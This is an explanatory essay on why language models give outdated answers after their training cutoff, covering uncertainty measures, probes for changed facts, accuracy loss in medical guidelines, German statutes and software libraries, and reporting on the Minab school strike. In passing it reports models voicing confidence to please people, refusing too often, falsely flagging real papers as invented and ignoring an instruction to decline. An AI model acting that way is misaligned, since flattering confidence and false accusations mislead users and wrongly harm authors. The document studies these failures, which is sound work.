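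Web search lets a model answer some questions it would otherwise have to decline. But when the search fails, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing.

Models can also abstain too often. A model that refuses every question makes no mistakes but is useless, and even the two-answer check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by ten percentage points. Penalised scoring discourages excessive abstention to some extent, because a right answer earns a point and an abstention earns nothing. The larger risk is setting the penalty too high for the actual use. With a penalty of 9, a model should withhold answers that are 85% likely to be right, which may suit questions about drug doses but would be irritating in a conversation about films. Testing a model at several penalties and counting the right answers it withholds would show whether it can adjust to the penalty.

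Another objection is that a model's stated confidence may not match its internal confidence. "I'm 90% sure" is generated text, and a model can learn that such phrases please people without learning when they are true. Kalai and colleagues propose testing the model's behavior instead. If a model is told to answer only when it is at least 75% sure, at least 75% of the answers it gives should be right. This check needs neither a stated percentage nor access to the model's internal probabilities, so it also works on closed models. It depends on the test questions resembling the ones people ask, and on the reference answers still being current.

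## Why confidence does not reveal an outdated answer

A model that has learned to withhold doubtful answers can still name the wrong coach for Northport. In this invented example, recent pages in the model's training text agreed that Beck was the coach, so training made "Beck" a very likely answer. Nothing in the weights records Falk's later appointment, so it doesn't lower the model's confidence, which reflects how consistently the training text supported "Beck".

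Suppose the model is 90% confident that Beck is the coach and also 90% confident about who designed the club's stadium in 1911. Both figures were well calibrated at the cutoff. By June 2026, turnover among coaches has cut the chance that "Beck" is right to 60%, as in the earlier example of the 100 clubs, while the answer about the architect still has a 90% chance of being right. An abstention threshold of 75% lets both answers through, and any threshold high enough to stop "Beck" would also stop the answer about the architect, because the model is equally confident in both.

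### Entropy and repeated answers

Researchers also use measures of uncertainty that take in more than the probability of one answer. Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(token) × log p(token)

A model that gives "Beck" 90% and "Ruiz" 10% has an entropy of about 0.33 (using natural logarithms). If it gives five names 20% each, its entropy is about 1.61. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability.

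Another approach extends the two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues used to more answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, SelfCheckGPT, which samples several outputs and looks for contradictions, since a model's answers should vary less when it has learned the fact. However, comparing exact words would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers.

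Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring entropy over meanings. Their method groups two answers together if each implies the other, then calculates entropy from each group's share of the answers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that names the capital of Canada as "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". Half the answers mean Toronto, a quarter mean Montreal and a quarter mean Vancouver, so the semantic entropy is about 1.04. If the model answers "Ottawa", "Ottawa is the capital" and "It's Ottawa", all the answers fall into one group and the semantic entropy is zero. This method takes more computation than token entropy because it always requires several answers, as *Hallucination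 Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

Researchers often compare such signals by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a detector of wrong answers, it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so when errors are rare, most of the answers flagged by a detector with a good AUROC can still be right.

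Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of tasks and models, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning. But Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for arbitrary errors, which vary from one attempt to the next. They warn that it doesn't help when a model has learned a consistent error from its training data.

Other studies confirm this limit. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and found an AUROC of only 0.58. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when a model's repeated answers all had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time. An outdated answer can be just as consistent. If the invented model answers "Beck" all ten times, the semantic entropy is zero.

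### A probe trained to detect change

Information may be present in a model's hidden states even if it doesn't affect the answer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to look for it. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

A positive score means "yes" and a negative score means "no". Training uses labeled examples and changes the probe but not the language model. The probe's weights form a direction, and the score measures how far a hidden state lies along it.

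A successful probe shows that the hidden state can be used to predict the label, but not that the model uses this information. The probe may also rely on something incidental. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) mentions answer length, cues in the question and accidental patterns in a dataset as possible confounders.

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe on a model's hidden state at the start of each answer to predict whether the fact in question had changed since the model's cutoff. They used 3,511 dated questions about 1,342 Wikidata facts, covering heads of government, head coaches, chairpersons and owners. They studied six open, post-trained models with 2 to 9 billion weights and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. When asked "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?", Llama 2, which has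 a cutoff of September 2022, answered Wolf, but Shapiro had since taken over.

A probe could do well by reading only the year in the question and ignoring the fact. For a model with a cutoff in 2022, later changes can't affect the right answer to a question about 2015, but they often affect the right answer to one about 2026. To prevent this shortcut, the researchers trained and tested the probe only on questions about years after the cutoff. They also kept all the questions about a given fact in either the training set or the test set. The AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98 without the restriction on years, and between 0.80 and 0.93 with it.

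The table shows the average AUROC across the six models for the probe and some of the other methods.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 |
| SAPLMA, a probe for correctness | 0.55 |
| Probe for semantic entropy | 0.56 |
| Probe for changed facts | 0.87 |

All eleven existing methods averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them because they are designed to detect doubtful or wrong answers, while the label here is whether the fact has changed. A model that learned little about an unchanged fact may be unsure of it. High entropy is then appropriate, but it counts as a false alarm in this test.

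Results for outdated answers alone are more direct evidence. These answers, like "Ruiz", name someone who had left before the cutoff, and the questions are about facts that have since changed again. A detector that flagged answers above the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the outdated answers. Almost a third of the outdated answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer.

Another probe could tell these outdated answers from fabricated ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. A developer with access to the hidden states might therefore be able to distinguish the two kinds of error, even though the model's layers contribute to them in nearly the same pattern.

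### Change, correctness and uncertainty

Elbadry and colleagues also trained probes for correctness and uncertainty, then measured the cosine of the angle between each of these directions and the change direction. A cosine of 0 means that two directions are perpendicular, and 1 means that they are the same. The cosines were at most 0.08 in absolute value. When they removed ten correctness or ten uncertainty directions from the hidden states and retrained the change probe, its AUROC changed by at most 0.006.

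An earlier version of the paper, *The Geometry of Forgetting*, concluded that methods based on correctness or uncertainty cannot detect change "by construction". That conclusion is too strong to draw from perpendicular directions. Llama 2's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so two random directions in it are typically almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that even two probes for truthfulness can be perpendicular when trained on different tasks.

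The angle between the directions also depends on how researchers find them. When Elbadry and colleagues used the difference between the average hidden states of two groups instead of a trained probe, the change direction overlapped with the other two, with absolute cosines of 0.09 to 0.60. The revised paper limits its conclusion to linear readings of these hidden states. Within that limit, there is good evidence that a probe for correctness misses information that a probe for change can use.

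### Checking one answer in five

A system could use the probe to decide which answers to look up. Elbadry and colleagues simulated this by ranking each model's answers with the probe and checking the top 20% against Wikidata. They repeated the test with other ranking methods.

| Ranking by | Outdated facts found |
|---|---|
| Random order | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
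| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
| How often the fact changed before the cutoff | 49% |
| Change probe | 63% |

Entropy found more than twice as many outdated facts as random checks did, so it can be useful even though its AUROC for changed facts was close to chance. The change probe also improved overall accuracy less than the table might suggest, to 76.5%, compared with 73.0% for entropy and 71.7% for random checks. Every checked answer was counted as correct, but a real search can fail or return an old page. The probe also left 37% of the outdated facts unchecked.

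A developer who uses a closed model can't read its hidden states, so ranking facts by their past changes may be more useful in practice. The ranking needs only a dated record and the model's cutoff, and it found nearly half of the outdated facts.

### How a model could represent a change it never saw

The probe succeeds even though the model's weights, trained on text up to March 2025, can't contain Falk's appointment in July. The probe's training labels come from a record made in April 2026, so it can learn from other facts which hidden states tend to go with a later change. The hidden state for Northport might reflect that coaches often leave, that the team was losing or that Beck's contract was about to end. The probe could then predict that Beck has left without any information about Falk.

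Earlier work supports part of this explanation by showing that models represent something about which facts tend to change. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes to separate facts that change, such as a player's club, from fixed facts that also have several answers, such as a country's neighbours. The probes were right 74% to 88% of the time on kinds of fact they had not been trained on, compared with 60% for a classifier that saw only the wording of the questions.

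Language models are not reliably less confident about facts that can change. Fierro and colleagues found that models were less confident about changeable facts, and Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) reproduced this result in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*. But on another dataset, DynamicQA, Dey and colleagues found no trend towards higher semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, for changeable facts. DynamicQA classifies facts as changeable based on Wikipedia edits, and more than half of those facts had an edit count of only two, so some may never have changed.

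All four kinds of fact in Elbadry and colleagues' main test are changeable, so the probe must do more than separate changeable facts from fixed ones. To see whether it only measured how often each fact changes, the researchers compared it with a volatility baseline that doesn't use the model at all:

risk of change = 1 − exp(−ρ × t)

Here ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff, and t is the number of years from the cutoff to the date in the question. If Northport's record covers the three years before March 2025, it has one change, from Ruiz to Beck, so ρ is 1/3. For a question about June 2026, t is 1.25 and the risk is about 34%.

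On the 92% of questions about facts that had changed before the cutoff, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.709, higher than any confidence-based method scored on the full set. The probe reached 0.905 on the same questions, so past volatility alone gives about half of the probe's advantage over chance. On the other 8%, the baseline has no past changes to use and performs at chance, but the probe still reached 0.777.

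The probe therefore detects more than the past rate of change. But the baseline is crude, because it assigns the same risk to a prime minister one month into a five-year term as to one facing an election next month, if their countries have changed leaders equally often. Text from before the cutoff would often include the election date, and the probe may benefit from such details. The probe's AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions in Dolma, a public collection of training text, and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest.

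To test the probe on unseen relations, such as a different kind of office or honour, Elbadry and colleagues extended the data to 18 relations, trained the probe on 17 and tested it on the one left out. The average AUROC was 0.821, compared with 0.882 when training included all 18. A probe trained only on the original four relations reached 0.785 on the 14 new ones. The probe therefore can't just have learned that coaches change more often than owners. But a general sign that a post will soon change hands would also carry over to new relations, so these results are compatible with forecasting.

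When two models were given identical questions about posts whose holder changed between their cutoffs, the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. This is the best evidence that the signal depends on the model, since the wording of the questions can't explain the difference. However, the later model's training text could include the new office-holder, which would make another change seem less likely. Each model also had its own probe, trained with labels for its own cutoff, so the probes may account for some of the difference.

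Most plausibly, the probe forecasts change from what the model learned before its cutoff, and does so better than a simple count of past changes. Sudden deaths would test this well, because nobody could have predicted them from earlier text. If the probe gave higher scores to posts whose holders died unexpectedly than to similar posts whose holders survived, information from after the cutoff would probably have reached the model or the probe.

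### A detector that failed

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* reports a much less successful probe for temporal conflict, in which a model has learned the newer answer but favors the older one. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.47 for the smallest model to 0.66 for Mistral. At the main threshold, Mistral's detector flagged 146 of 1,337 test questions. Only 16 of those were conflicts, and it missed another 55 conflicts.

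An earlier version of the test gave higher AUROCs, from 0.60 to 0.69, but it let questions about the same subject appear in both training and testing. When the researchers corrected this, the AUROC fell for every model. Elbadry and colleagues also kept facts separate between training and testing, so such a leak doesn't explain why their probe did better. The two studies differ in several other ways.

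| | Elbadry and colleagues | *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe predicts | Whether the fact changed after the cutoff | Whether the model prefers an old answer despite having learned the new one |
| Models | Six with post-training | Four base models |
| Questions | Dated | Undated |
| Hidden state | Start of the answer | End of the question |
| AUROC | 0.80 to 0.93 | 0.47 to 0.66 |

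The difference in what is being predicted may matter most. Whether a post has changed hands is a fact about the world that the post's history helps to predict, while a conflict depends on the particular model, and many of the conflicts in this study may be near ties. The detector also had few examples to learn from, with 123 conflicts in the training set for the smallest model and 399 for the largest.

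The successful probe can't replace the failed one. Suppose Beck were still Northport's coach and the model answered "Ruiz". The coach would not have changed since the cutoff, so a change probe should give the answer a low score even though it is outdated. In Elbadry and colleagues' tests, all six models' probes gave such answers negative scores on average.

Both studies used versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, so a direct comparison would be fairly easy. Researchers could train both kinds of probe on the base and post-trained versions of each model, with and without a date in the question. Both probes would use the same facts, number of positive examples and position in the text. If the change probe worked in every condition and the conflict probe still failed, the difference in what they were trained to detect would explain the gap. If both worked only on post-trained models or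 dated questions, the setup would be the more likely cause.

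## How accuracy falls after release in medicine, law and software

It would help developers to know how many of a model's answers are outdated, even if they can't tell which ones. A new model's test scores measure how often it correctly answered a fixed set of questions around the time of release. People then use the model for a year or more and ask it other questions while the facts change, so the scores don't show how many of its answers are outdated.

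A test score's margin of error accounts for luck in the choice of questions but not for changes after the model's release. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 test questions right, the usual 95% margin is about two percentage points either way. That margin applies to later questions only if they come from the same source as the test questions and the answer key stays correct. Over time, accuracy can fall by far more than two points.

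### Changed questions and changed answers

A distribution shift is a change, after training, in the questions a system receives or in their correct answers. Some notation helps to separate the two. Let P_t(q) be the share of all questions at time t that are question q. Let r_t(q) be 1 if the model's answer to q is right at that time and 0 if it is wrong. Then

accuracy at time t = Σ P_t(q) × r_t(q)

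If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the change in accuracy since release (time 0) is exactly

Σ [P_t(q) − P_0(q)] × r_0(q) + Σ P_t(q) × [r_t(q) − r_0(q)]

The left-hand sum is the effect of people asking different questions, with responses graded against the answers that were correct on the day of release. Researchers often call this covariate shift. An example is users of the invented model asking about tax instead of football. The right-hand sum is the effect of changes in the correct answers, often called concept shift, such as when Falk replaces Beck as Northport's coach.

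The same error can be classed under changed answers or new questions, depending on how the question is worded. The answer to "Who coaches Northport?" changed in July 2025. "Who coached Northport in June 2026?" has only ever had one answer, but it counts as a new question because hardly anyone would have asked it in 2025. The model is equally wrong in both cases, but the wording matters when comparing studies because some use dated questions and others don't.

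### A fifth of the answers in eighteen months

Suppose half the questions people ask the invented model are about things like coaches or prices, and 30% of these facts change each year. The other half are about facts that never change. At the cutoff, the model answers 90% of each half correctly.

After 18 months, 0.7^1.5, or about 58.6%, of the changeable facts are still the same, so 41.4% have changed. Changeable facts account for half of the questions, so about 21% of the answers that were once correct are now outdated. The model's accuracy has fallen from 90% to about 71%, although the model itself has not changed.

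The result depends heavily on the mix of questions.

| Share of questions about changeable facts | Once-correct answers now outdated | Accuracy after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 86% |
| 30% | 12% | 79% |
| 50% | 21% | 71% |
| 80% | 33% | 60% |

A developer may not know which row applies. Test writers choose their questions before release, and those questions may not resemble what users will ask. If other companies build the model into their own products, the developer may see few of the users' questions.

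The mix of questions can also change. Suppose a news app adopts the model, and the share of questions about changeable facts rises from 50% to 80%. On the day of release, this would not have affected overall accuracy, because the model was equally accurate on both kinds of question. Eighteen months later, it increases the loss of accuracy from 19 points to 30.

Knowing the average rate of change isn't enough either. If half of the changeable facts change at a rate of 60% a year and the rest never change, the average rate in the first year is 30%. But after three years 47% of all these facts have changed, compared with 66% if every fact had the same 30% rate, because most of the facts that were going to change did so in the first year.

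The simplest way to reduce this uncertainty is to measure the model's accuracy again. A developer who picked 200 recent questions at random and checked the model's answers by hand would know its current accuracy to within about six percentage points, which is enough to tell the first row of the table from the last.

### Early warnings

Lazaridou and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models perform worse the longer after their training period the test text was written. They argued that developers should test models on text from after that period. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes later research in which legal text classifiers trained on older periods did substantially worse on text from later ones. It also cites results from FreshBench, a test built from dated papers, news articles and Wikipedia edits, on which newer models were more capable but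 often lost accuracy faster after release.

Part of that faster loss may occur because a model that knows more facts at release has more that can become outdated. In the example above, a model that starts at 90% loses 19 points in 18 months, while one that starts at 50% loses only 10.

Epic, which makes medical records software, had supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the threshold tested, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. In 2022, the medical news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended training it on a hospital's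 own data before use.

The Michigan patients came from a different place and period than Epic's, and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. The gap is therefore good evidence that the accuracy a developer reports may not hold in a new setting, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy falls over time. To isolate the effect of time, researchers need questions whose correct answers changed on a known date, and medical guidelines provide many of them.

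### Medical guidelines

Professional bodies revise their guidelines every few years. For example, an obesity treatment recommended in the 2018 Korean guideline may no longer be recommended in the 2024 version. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) used such revisions to build a test called TempoMed-Bench. They collected about 23,000 papers, arranged the guidelines among them into 3,411 sequences, each from one organisation on one topic, and used language models to find and check the differences between versions.

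This produced 721 multiple-choice questions. Each offers the current recommendation, the earlier one, two plausible recommendations that appear in neither version, and "I don't know". The researchers asked every question with the options in three orders, because models can favour options in a particular position.

GPT-5 chose the current recommendation in 71% of its responses, the earlier one in 15% and one of the invented ones in 3%. The rest were "I don't know" or unusable. The much smaller Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, chose the current recommendation in 55%, the earlier one in 25% and an invented one in 14%. When GPT-5 picked a wrong recommendation, it picked the earlier, outdated one 84% of the time, compared with 64% for Llama and 33% for a model picking wrong recommendations at random. However, even a model that had learned neither guideline might pick the earlier recommendation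 more than 33% of the time if it sounded more plausible than the invented ones.

Guan and colleagues then sorted the questions by the year of the current guideline. The models' accuracy fell roughly linearly from older guidelines to newer ones, with no sudden drop at the knowledge cutoff. The researchers suggest that newer recommendations appear less often in training text, which is also a likely reason effective cutoffs can fall before stated ones. A doctor who relied on a model for every guideline up to its stated cutoff would therefore get some of its least accurate answers on the most recent of them.

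The gradual decline also means that a model can still answer some questions about guidelines published just after its cutoff. Its training data may include the clinical trials that led to a new recommendation, and it can sometimes pick the right option by elimination. But the test averages only about 38 questions per year, and each year's guidelines concern different diseases, so a small, sudden drop at the cutoff could be hard to see.

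When a question named the year of the earlier guideline, accuracy was 25% to 54% of the level for current guidelines. Among responses that chose a recommendation, GPT-5 was right 80% of the time about current guidelines and 38% of the time about earlier ones. This matters to anyone reading old patient records, often to judge whether a treatment was right by the standards of its time.

The researchers also tested whether models know when a recommendation changed. For every year from 2000 to 2026, they asked each model whether it agreed with the old recommendation and with the new one, according to the latest guideline at the time. A model that knows the dates should accept the old recommendation until the revision and the new one from then on. GPT-5 did this in 3.6% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern. The test is strict because each case involves 54 answers. If one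 wrong answer is enough to fail a case, a model that is 98% reliable on each answer would still fail about two-thirds of the time.

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, a 2025 study, found a much sharper effect on a single topic, COVID-19 treatment. Its 363 multiple-choice questions were generated from recommendations that changed between the 25 August 2021 and 26 June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's guidelines. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose cutoffs came before the newer version, did significantly worse than models with later cutoffs. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B all scored over 90%.

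The study concludes that the improvement is partly explained by the dates the training data covers, not just by model size. But the later models were also better in general, so they might have scored higher even on questions about recommendations that never changed. The study didn't include such questions. If the older models had matched the newer ones on those and fallen behind only on the revised recommendations, that would have been strong evidence that the training cutoff mattered.

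The two medical studies can both be right. The COVID-19 study compares different models on a subject that people wrote about extensively, so any model with a late enough cutoff had plenty of text to learn from. TempoMed-Bench follows individual models across many subjects, most of them far less discussed. GPT-4o scored over 90% on the COVID-19 questions but 45% on TempoMed-Bench, where it answered "I don't know" 37% of the time.

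### Amended statutes

Outdated knowledge is even easier to test for in law, because an amendment takes effect on a particular day. Until the end of 2024, a German tenant who objected to a termination notice on grounds of hardship had to do so in writing, with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. A model that learned only the older rule will wrongly treat an objection emailed in February 2025 as invalid.

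Prior and colleagues built 115 questions like this one from amendments to six German statutes after 1 November 2024. They also built 197 questions about earlier events to which an older version of the law applies. A language model drafted 697 questions in all. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer rejected more than half, for example because the amendment only changed the wording or because both versions led to the same result.

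The team tested two models with training cutoffs before November 2024. Each answered the 115 questions from stored knowledge alone and again with statutory text in force on the date in the question. Another language model graded the answers, and its scores agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192. The table shows the share of answers that got full marks. The ranges cover two methods of finding the statutory text.

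| Model | Information supplied | Right outcome | Right version of the law | Right reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | None | 40% | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Dated statutes | 83% | 73–75% | 46–50% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | None | 24% | 5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Dated statutes | 83–87% | 70–71% | 50–51% |

Prior and colleagues point out that guessing would be right about half the time, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer. Both models did worse than that. Outdated knowledge should produce this result, because the reviewers had kept only questions whose answers differ under the old and new rules. A model that remembered the old law perfectly would get every yes-or-no question wrong.

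The models improved greatly when given dated statutes, which suggests that they mostly lacked the current text, not the ability to apply it. Even with the statutes, their reasoning earned full marks only about half the time.

When answering from stored knowledge, GPT-5.1 never declined a question, while Claude declined 22 times. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions were to rely only on the legal texts provided and to say so if they were insufficient. No texts were provided in this condition, so a model that followed the instructions literally would have declined every question. Still, GPT-5.1 had 69 wrong or partly wrong outcomes, even though the instructions explicitly allowed it to decline.

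A later training cutoff doesn't fully solve the problem, because a lawyer handling an old case needs the law of that date, and a model that has learned a later amendment may apply it to events from before it took effect. In one of the questions about older law, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. That was unlawful at the time, but a rule that took effect on 24 August 2017 would have allowed it. On 113 questions that depended on a single provision, GPT-5.2 reached the right outcome from stored knowledge 50% of the time, DeepSeek V3.2 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 35%.

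These figures cover only questions about provisions that had changed, so they don't measure a model's accuracy on legal questions in general. To estimate the overall loss of accuracy, a law firm would need to know how many of its questions concern recent amendments. If such questions made up 5% of the total, and accuracy on them fell from 83% to 40%, the firm's overall accuracy would fall by only about two points. A firm that specialises in new legislation could see most of that 43-point drop.

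### Changed software libraries

Programmers rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that other people maintain and revise. Maintainers usually mark a function as deprecated, which warns programmers to stop using it, before removing it in a later version. Pandas, a widely used Python library for working with tables, removed its `append` method for tables in April 2023. Years of tutorials and forum answers still use the method, so a model can easily learn to use it too.

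A program that calls a removed function stops with an error, so the problem is easy to notice. A function that keeps its name but behaves differently can be worse, because the program may run and produce a wrong result. *RustEvo²* (2025) tested language models on 588 changes to functions in the programming language Rust and its libraries. On average, the models completed 56.1% of tasks involving changes from before their cutoff and 32.5% of those involving later changes. They succeeded on 65.8% of tasks involving functions that had newly become a stable part of the language, but only 38.0% of those involving functions whose behaviour had changed.

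As in law, the right version is sometimes an older one. Many companies keep a program on an old version of a library for years because updating it might break something else. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) sets 328 Python problems, each for a stated library version, and runs the model's code to check it. Leading commercial models of the time solved 48% to 51% of them. Some of the failures may have come from ordinary programming mistakes rather than poor knowledge of versions.

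Models have become much better at programming since then, and coding agents can now run a program, read the error message and try again. That should catch most calls to functions that no longer exist. It helps less when a function still runs but behaves differently, unless the programmer has a test that checks the result.

### Real papers that look invented

Conferences have begun checking submissions for made-up references, after an audit found them in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Some tools use language models to decide whether a reference is genuine. These models may mistake a real paper published after their training cutoff for a made-up one, just as they may reject real news from after the cutoff.

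*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured the false-positive rate, which is the share of genuine references that a model wrongly flags as invented. Its main test mixes invented references with genuine ones, most of them to papers published between 2021 and 2023. A separate set has 300 genuine references to papers from 2024 and 2025, and 148 invented ones.

GPT-5.1's false-positive rate was 41.1% on the older papers and 75.9% on the recent ones. Suppose a conference uses it to check 1,000 references, of which 20 are invented. GPT-5.1 would wrongly flag about 400 of the 980 real references if they were all to older papers, and about 740 if they were all to recent ones. Each flag is in effect an accusation against an author, and somebody has to check it.

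Eight of the twelve models tested without search or other tools had false accusation rates between 59.5% and 88.7% on the recent papers. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did moderately well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had the latest cutoffs among the Anthropic models, stayed at 12.0% and 7.3%, almost the same as on older papers. Reminding models of their cutoff in the prompt reduced false accusations, but mostly because the models then declined to judge.

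Kim and colleagues don't claim that a later cutoff caused the better results. The two Claude models come from one company, and they may have recognised the recent papers because their training data included the same bibliographic records. A test of whether Opus 4.7 could name a paper's authors from its title suggested that memory wasn't the main explanation, but the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

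The same study found that an old score may also no longer apply because the model's answers to the same questions have changed. The team tested the two Claude models on the older papers in May 2026 and again in September. Opus 4.7's false-positive rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, and Sonnet 4.6's from 12.7% to 16.1%, although the references and correct answers were the same. These increases were larger than the difference between old and recent papers that the study set out to measure. The team reached the models through an intermediary, so the change could have come from there or from Anthropic's own service. In either case, the results did not fit the formula for distribution shift, which assumes that a model keeps giving the same answers to the same questions.

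### Old input data: the school in Minab

A model with current training data will still give an outdated answer if it relies on an outdated document. If Northport's website still lists Ruiz as coach and a system copies that page into the model's context, retraining the model won't correct the page. Old training data and old input data can cause the same wrong answer, but they need different remedies.

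On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports 156 deaths, including 120 children.

The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Iranian Revolutionary Guards' navy, and its site had once been part of their base, according to The New York Times (2026). *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the military hadn't updated its intelligence record after the site changed. On this account, the outdated information was in a target record, not in a language model's weights.

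US officials have said little on the record. In March, the Pentagon told Reuters (2026) that "the incident is under investigation". According to Airwars, by June the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians, but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guards base. The Pentagon had not released its findings when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November.

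Most of what is known therefore comes from unnamed sources. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) in March that the initial investigation pointed to the US military. Two sources told Reuters that the officials who prepared the target appeared to have used outdated intelligence.

A week later, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. The compound had probably been on a target list the military had compiled over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school, and public sources mentioned the school, but analysts either missed this or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since even an internet search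 could have revealed the school.

Later reports describe a larger role for the technology. The strike came during a campaign that used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. It helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In July, CNN reported that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's targeting platform displayed alerts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes this to three sources. The Decoder describes a *Los Angeles Times* report that the military had missed a note identifying the building as a school.

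Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike* reports that a Bloomberg investigation in September blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, reliance on AI, a rushed targeting process and deep cuts to the teams that protect civilians. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists similar causes and attributes them to Pentagon investigators. The two articles may rest on the same reporting, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault. When Bloomberg asked the Defense Intelligence Agency about flaws in the target databases it runs, the agency didn't address them directly and described its analysts' work as thorough.

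The March and September accounts differ in emphasis but are compatible. People could have left an old entry in the database, and a fast, partly automated process could have given reviewers too little time to notice it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said that if AI merely copies existing military tasks, "it can speed up that type of error".

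Without the Pentagon's findings, nobody outside the investigation can say with confidence why the record was still out of date, who should have checked it, or whether Maven suggested this target or moved it up the list. Albergotti reports that Maven uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents, but that doesn't show that one of them handled a document about the school. None of these reports attributes the strike to a language model's knowledge cutoff. A newer model given the same record would have received the same error. A recent satellite image or a check on the date of the entry might have revealed it.

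## Searching the web and using retrieved documents

Web search lets a chatbot name Falk as Northport's coach even though the model in this invented example learned only about Ruiz and Beck. But the chatbot has to recognise when to search, then find a page that is still correct and use it. If it finds an outdated page, the model may abandon a correct answer it learned in training.

### Five steps from question to answer

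Suppose a user asks in June 2026 who coaches Northport. A typical system goes through five steps, each of which can fail.

1. **Decide whether to search.** If the system relies on stored knowledge, it answers "Beck" and the other steps never happen.
2. **Write the query.** "Northport head coach June 2026" should bring up recent news. A model that assumes Beck is still in charge might search for "Beck Northport interview" and get pages from 2024.
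3. **Rank the results.** Only the top few pages go into the context. A long profile of Beck may match the query better than a short report of Falk's appointment.
4. **Read the pages.** The model may pick out the assistant coach's name, or overlook that a report describes a proposed appointment.
5. **Settle conflicts with stored knowledge.** The model may reject a correct page, as Gemini did when it took real search results for fiction, or it may accept an outdated one.

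If each of the five steps independently succeeded 95% of the time, all five would succeed only 77% of the time. A system can recover from some failures by reading the first results and searching again, but not from a failure to search at all.

### When a search is worth its cost

Searching for every question would avoid that problem, but live search takes computing power and makes users wait. A simple rule is to search if

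chance that the stored answer is outdated × cost of an outdated answer > cost of searching

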